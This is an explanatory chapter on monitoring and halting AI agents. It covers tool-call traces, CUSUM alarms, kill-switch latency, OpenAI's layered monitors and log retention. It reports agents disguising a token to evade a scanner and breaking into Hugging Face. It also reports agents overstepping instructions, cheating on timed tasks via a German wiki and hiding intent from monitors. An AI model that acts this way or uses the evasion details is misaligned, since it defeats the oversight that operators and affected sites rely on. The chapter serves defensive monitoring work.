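A shop that can't tell whether a suspicious session is malicious can still limit any damage by noticing the session early and slowing it down. The agent's operator can do more, because it knows the task and can stop the agent. Both need a trace, the ordered record of an agent's steps, and a way to act on it while the agent is still working.

### From a recorded step to a halt

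In an earlier example, a support contractor's agent copied 200,000 customer records over twelve days because a manager had asked which customers might leave. The contractor could have monitored the agent as follows:

1. The agent's software records each tool call with the time, a job number, the destination and the result. One entry might show that the agent requested customer 4,117 from the shop's API at 10:04:05 and received one record.
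2. Fixed rules check each call before it goes out. They might let the agent read from the shop's API but block deletions and all other destinations.
3. A program compares recent activity with normal activity and calculates a score, for instance from the number of different customers looked up each hour.
4. If the score is too high, a second model or a person reads the trace alongside the task and decides whether the task really requires every record.
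5. The contractor limits the agent to fewer records, pauses it until the manager answers, or stops it and cancels its key.

The rules can stop an action before it happens because a program can compare a destination with a list almost instantly. A model takes seconds to review a trace and a person takes minutes, so the agent has usually acted by the time they finish. The agent should have to wait for the review before it does anything hard to undo, such as deleting a database.

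Like the signature-based filters described earlier, checks on single calls miss harm that builds up over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked an attempt that contained a login token, the model disguised the token so that no single step would trigger the scanner. OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of steps. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

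The same model once spent an hour looking for a way to publish a result on GitHub, although its user had told it to post only to Slack. A monitor that checked the trace every ten minutes would have had several chances to detect this before the upload.

### Where to collect the trace

An operator can record an agent's activity in the agent's own software or at a network gateway, a machine that all the agent's traffic should pass through. The site the agent visits keeps its own logs.

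| Collection point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Task, reasoning, tool calls and their results | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| Network gateway | Destination, time and amount of traffic | The task, and usually the contents of encrypted requests |
| Visited site | Exact requests and changes to its data | The task, often the operator, and activity on other sites |

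Suppose an agent writes and runs a script that sends 10,000 requests to a wiki. The agent's software may record only one tool call. The gateway records the traffic to the wiki, but unless it can decrypt the requests, its records don't show whether the script is reading pages or changing them. The wiki can record every change, but not the reason for it.

An operator who compares the records can spot contradictions, such as one tool call in the trace and thousands of requests at the gateway. The records also need to be stored where the agent can't alter them. During the July attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an administrator can often change or delete the logs stored on a machine.

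### Detecting a change with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a simple way to score deviations. Each minute, the monitor counts the agent's requests, x, and updates a score S:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

The monitor keeps a running total, S, of the requests an agent sends each minute above an allowance k. S falls when the agent sends fewer than k, but never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance is a little above the agent's normal rate, and h determines how much excess the monitor tolerates. Suppose an agent normally sends 20 requests a minute, k is 25 and h is 60. If the agent starts sending 45 requests a minute when S is zero, S grows by 20 a minute and the monitor raises an alarm in the fourth minute.

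| Minute | Requests | S |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 45 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 45 | 80 (alarm) |

No alarm goes off in the third minute because S has reached 60 but not exceeded it. The zero in the formula keeps S from falling below zero while an agent is idle. Without it, eight idle hours would lower S to −12,000, and the agent could then send 45 requests a minute for ten hours before setting off the alarm.

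CUSUM also detects the slow increase that the moving average missed in the earlier section on limits. If this agent's rate rises by one request per minute every minute, CUSUM raises the alarm in the sixteenth minute, when the agent is sending 36 requests per minute.

The threshold h is roughly the number of requests above the allowance that an agent can send before the alarm. An agent sending 30 requests a minute triggers the alarm after 13 minutes, with 65 requests above the allowance. At 26 a minute, the alarm takes 61 minutes and the excess is 61 requests. A higher h causes fewer false alarms from short bursts but lets more requests through.

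An agent that stays at 24 requests a minute never triggers the alarm, although it sends 34,560 requests a day. The contractor's agent sent only 12 a minute, so the contractor would have to count how many different customers are looked up, rather than how many requests are sent. The contractor's ten workers together look up at most about 100 customers an hour. With k at 150 an hour and h at 600, an agent that opens 720 records an hour would trigger the alarm within two hours, after at most 1,440 of the 200,000 records. A rush of genuine calls could also trigger it, so someone should review the alarm before blocking the key.

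### How delay adds to the damage

The number of harmful requests that get through is the agent's request rate multiplied by the time it takes to stop the agent. If an agent sends 200 requests a second and the system takes 35 seconds to stop it, 7,000 requests get through.

The delay before anyone decides to stop the agent is usually much longer than the time the stop takes to work. If that delay is 30 minutes, the same agent sends another 360,000 requests, and making the stop instantaneous would reduce the total by only about 2%. A rate limit of two requests a second would help more, because the agent could then send at most 3,600 requests in those 30 minutes.

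Rate times delay is a poor measure of damage when one request can do most of it. The contractor's agent opens seven records in 35 seconds, but an agent with a stolen administrator password might be able to delete all of them with one request.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack began during security evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitors covered the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

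OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, sets out four layers of automated review. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the later layers use more computing power on fewer cases:

1. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, look for patterns linked to misbehaviour. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
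2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the longer history, and can run code in isolation to check evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This sample is much more likely to catch misbehaviour that recurs than a single quick act. If the probes miss a new kind of misbehaviour, a single instance has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer this way. If it recurs in 45 separately sampled pieces of activity, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 90% (1 − 0.95⁴⁵).

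When OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, Codex, the activity skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model. The same happens during reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The reviewing model checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. An agent can do a lot in one long turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

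In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Pausing when unsure is sensible for a training run but would be expensive for a shop's checkout. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

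According to OpenAI, by late October the monitors covered every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most work with somewhat less capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, extends the claim to "most internal and external deployment settings" and reports that no frontier training has live internet access. This leaves out an unknown amount of customers' use, and customers' agents are the ones most likely to visit other people's websites.

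*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes gaps in the monitoring as it stood on July 21, before OpenAI had finished these changes.

The reviewing model depends partly on agents writing down what they intend. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often state a plan to cheat openly in their reasoning, where another model can find it. But when OpenAI penalised such thoughts during training, most of the cheating continued and the models hid their intent. Newer models may also reveal less without any such penalty. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much its reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour. Records of actions, such as tool calls and network logs, therefore become more important.

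### The halt system

On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut a research job off from its model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives a unique number.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
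3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a researcher orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as terminated, and the engines refuse all further requests from that job.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers constantly change the code of their jobs, while the engines are few and uniform. A faulty or compromised job can't skip the check, because the engines perform it. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request. This is safe, but one broken service can halt all the research that depends on it.

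The stop can take up to 35 seconds because a cache saves the engines from querying Control Room on every request. A shop that issues tokens to agents faces the same trade-off. If it receives 200 requests a second, checking each one requires 200 lookups a second. Checking every 35 seconds reduces that to one lookup per 7,000 requests, but a cancelled token may keep working for up to 35 seconds.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order, and that the underlying process may keep running without its model. A script that an agent had already started could presumably go on sending requests to a website. The operator would also have to end the process or cut its network connection to protect outsiders.

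### What tests of monitors have measured

As with detectors of undeclared agents, false alarms can far outnumber real ones, and someone has to review every alert. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, five of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 2% of the others. It would raise about 204 alerts a day, about 200 of them false, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 34 hours.

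A second reviewer that dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones would leave about 14 alerts, or a little over two hours' work. But the two stages together would catch only 81% of the harmful sessions (0.9 × 0.9). Each further stage would reduce the work but could also dismiss more harmful sessions.

Published tests of monitors rarely give both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. In July, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor switched on. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more than before and missed only low-severity cases, but it gave no rates. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the replays were not an exact test.

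OpenAI later replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack through a new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have been plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI built the system after studying this attack, so the replay is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

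Better evidence comes from a live case in September, when a model reached the internet from a training run that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. This one success doesn't establish a detection rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many incidents the monitors missed. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts led to a stop.

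*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026, compares systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that look for malicious users. Both use probes first and then a language model for suspicious cases. Known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method that Google DeepMind tested for cyberattack requests. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that noticed the repeated failures could ban the account before an attempt succeeded. Neither system was designed to catch an agent that misbehaves on its own.

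### The German wiki

A case from May to July 2026 shows what a site can learn from its own logs. DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents from OpenAI then made more than 15,000 edits, using the wiki as a message board to exchange answers to timed tasks and tips for cheating. Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026).

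| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| May 24 | Agents begin posting on DseWiki |
| June 2 | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| June 16 | A week of about 13,000 edits begins |
| June 19 | Agents notice the deletions and make backup pages |
| June 22 | The activity stops |
| July 1–2 | A last burst of edits appears, on a different topic |
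| Late August | Outside researchers find the posts |
| September 4 | The researchers and Reuters publish the story |
| September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

The German wiki's moderator noticed the agents' edits in June, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August. The moderator had no way to know that the edits were part of a larger problem at an AI company. At 30 seconds per edit, undoing the 13,000 edits made in one week would have taken about 108 hours.

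An alarm would have been easy to set on a site that normally gets two edits a year, but a useful response would have been harder. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reports more than 3,700 agent names, which works out at an average of fewer than five edits per name, so a limit per account would have done little. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The moderator could have stopped almost all the edits by temporarily blocking Azure's network addresses from editing. This would have disrupted little, because the wiki had hardly any human editors.

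The logs were weaker evidence of who was responsible. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose such a name. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other companies. The researchers also found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses opened the wiki. Together these clues made a good case that OpenAI was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed it. The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* notes that the researchers still couldn't tell whether the agents had been in training or in an evaluation. OpenAI's internal traces would presumably show which it was.

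Other people then searched elsewhere for the agents' odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that one volunteer group traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Much of this activity was unconfirmed, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company.

It is unclear when OpenAI learned of the agents' activity. The researchers inferred from the visits that its employees had probably discovered the activity and shut it down in June. Reuters' sources said in early September that officials had learned of it "weeks ago". Both accounts could be true if the staff who stopped the agents did not tell senior officials, or did not understand what they had found. The sources also said that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had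 discouraged one.

In its statement, OpenAI did not say what it had known or when. It said its agents had written to "several internet sites" and that it had regarded this as misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended), similar to cases it had already published, but it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* treats this distinction as real because only the attack had security consequences for another organisation, though the distinction would matter less to a volunteer with thousands of pages to delete.

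### Who must be told

An operator that finds its agent misbehaving on someone else's site should tell the site's owner first, because the owner can check for damage and change passwords. Users whose data the agent touched, regulators and the public may also need to know.

On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for telling the public about misalignment. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the target times.

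| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | None |

OpenAI's framework puts cases that may require notifying another organisation on a track with no deadline. OpenAI said it would have put the Hugging Face attack there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore has firm targets for the incidents that matter least to site owners. Complex cases take longer to explain, but OpenAI could set a deadline just for a short notice to the affected site, which needs no full explanation.

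OpenAI published six reports with the framework and warned that they don't show how often misalignment occurs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one of the incidents, from October 2025, in which a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. The public learned of it eleven months later. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

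In the European Union, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Nolan. The Next Web adds that a code of practice OpenAI has signed allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

These rules have several gaps. A wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of the categories. Reports go to authorities, not the public, so the people who run an affected site may never see them. The code's deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that monitors its agents poorly may never have to report. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot check whether it was on time.

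No US law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that even the transparency laws already passed in the US would not have covered it, and called on lawmakers to expand them.

Disclosure helps a site only after the event. The Wikimedia Foundation, which had to work out for itself which traffic came from OpenAI, wants help sooner. It says AI companies should, at a minimum, run their systems so that non-profit site owners can easily identify those systems and choose how to deal with them. Signed requests could meet much of this demand if operators signed everything their agents send.

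Operators could go further and put a random job number in each signed request, much like the session level in Cloudflare's delegation plan. A site that had trouble with an agent could send the number to the operator, which could stop that one job and look up its trace. This would not help with an agent that escapes its operator's controls and sends unsigned requests, as some agents in the 2026 incidents might have done.

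### How long to keep the logs

Researchers could reconstruct the wiki episode because the site had kept its edit history. They used it to rebuild the many pages that the moderator had deleted, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They started about two months after the main activity ended, so they would have found almost nothing if the site had erased its history after 30 days.

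Keeping full traces for a long time also builds up a second copy of everything an agent has seen. If a support agent opens 1,000 customer records a day and the operator keeps full traces for a year, the log holds up to 365,000 copies of records. Anyone who steals the log gets those copies without breaking into the customer database. Traces can also contain passwords, private messages and anything users confided in their prompts.

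A web log can expose secrets. Nolan reports that agents requested one Vanderbilt University address tens of thousands of times, and that the university's public statistics page displayed the agents' queries, including another person's access key.

An operator can reduce the risk by keeping different parts of the trace for different lengths of time. It might delete prompts and page contents after 30 days, but keep times, destinations, tool names and job numbers for a year. The remaining record would still show that an agent had sent 13,000 edits to a wiki in June, though not what it wrote. When a monitor raises an alarm or a site complains, the operator can preserve the full trace for that job alone.

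The agent's software can also replace passwords and card numbers with placeholders before it writes a log entry. This makes some investigations harder, since staff may need to know which stolen key an agent used. The software could instead log a code calculated from the key and a separate secret, which would let staff match two uses of the same key without seeing the key itself.

Automated review lets most conversations go unread by people, but someone still has to be able to read the rest. The monitoring system has access to every conversation, and a curious employee might too. The operator should therefore restrict access to flagged cases and record who opens them. Some business customers want their provider to keep no content, for good reasons such as medical confidentiality. Those customers have to keep the traces themselves, because otherwise nobody could establish afterwards whether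 an agent had followed its instructions.
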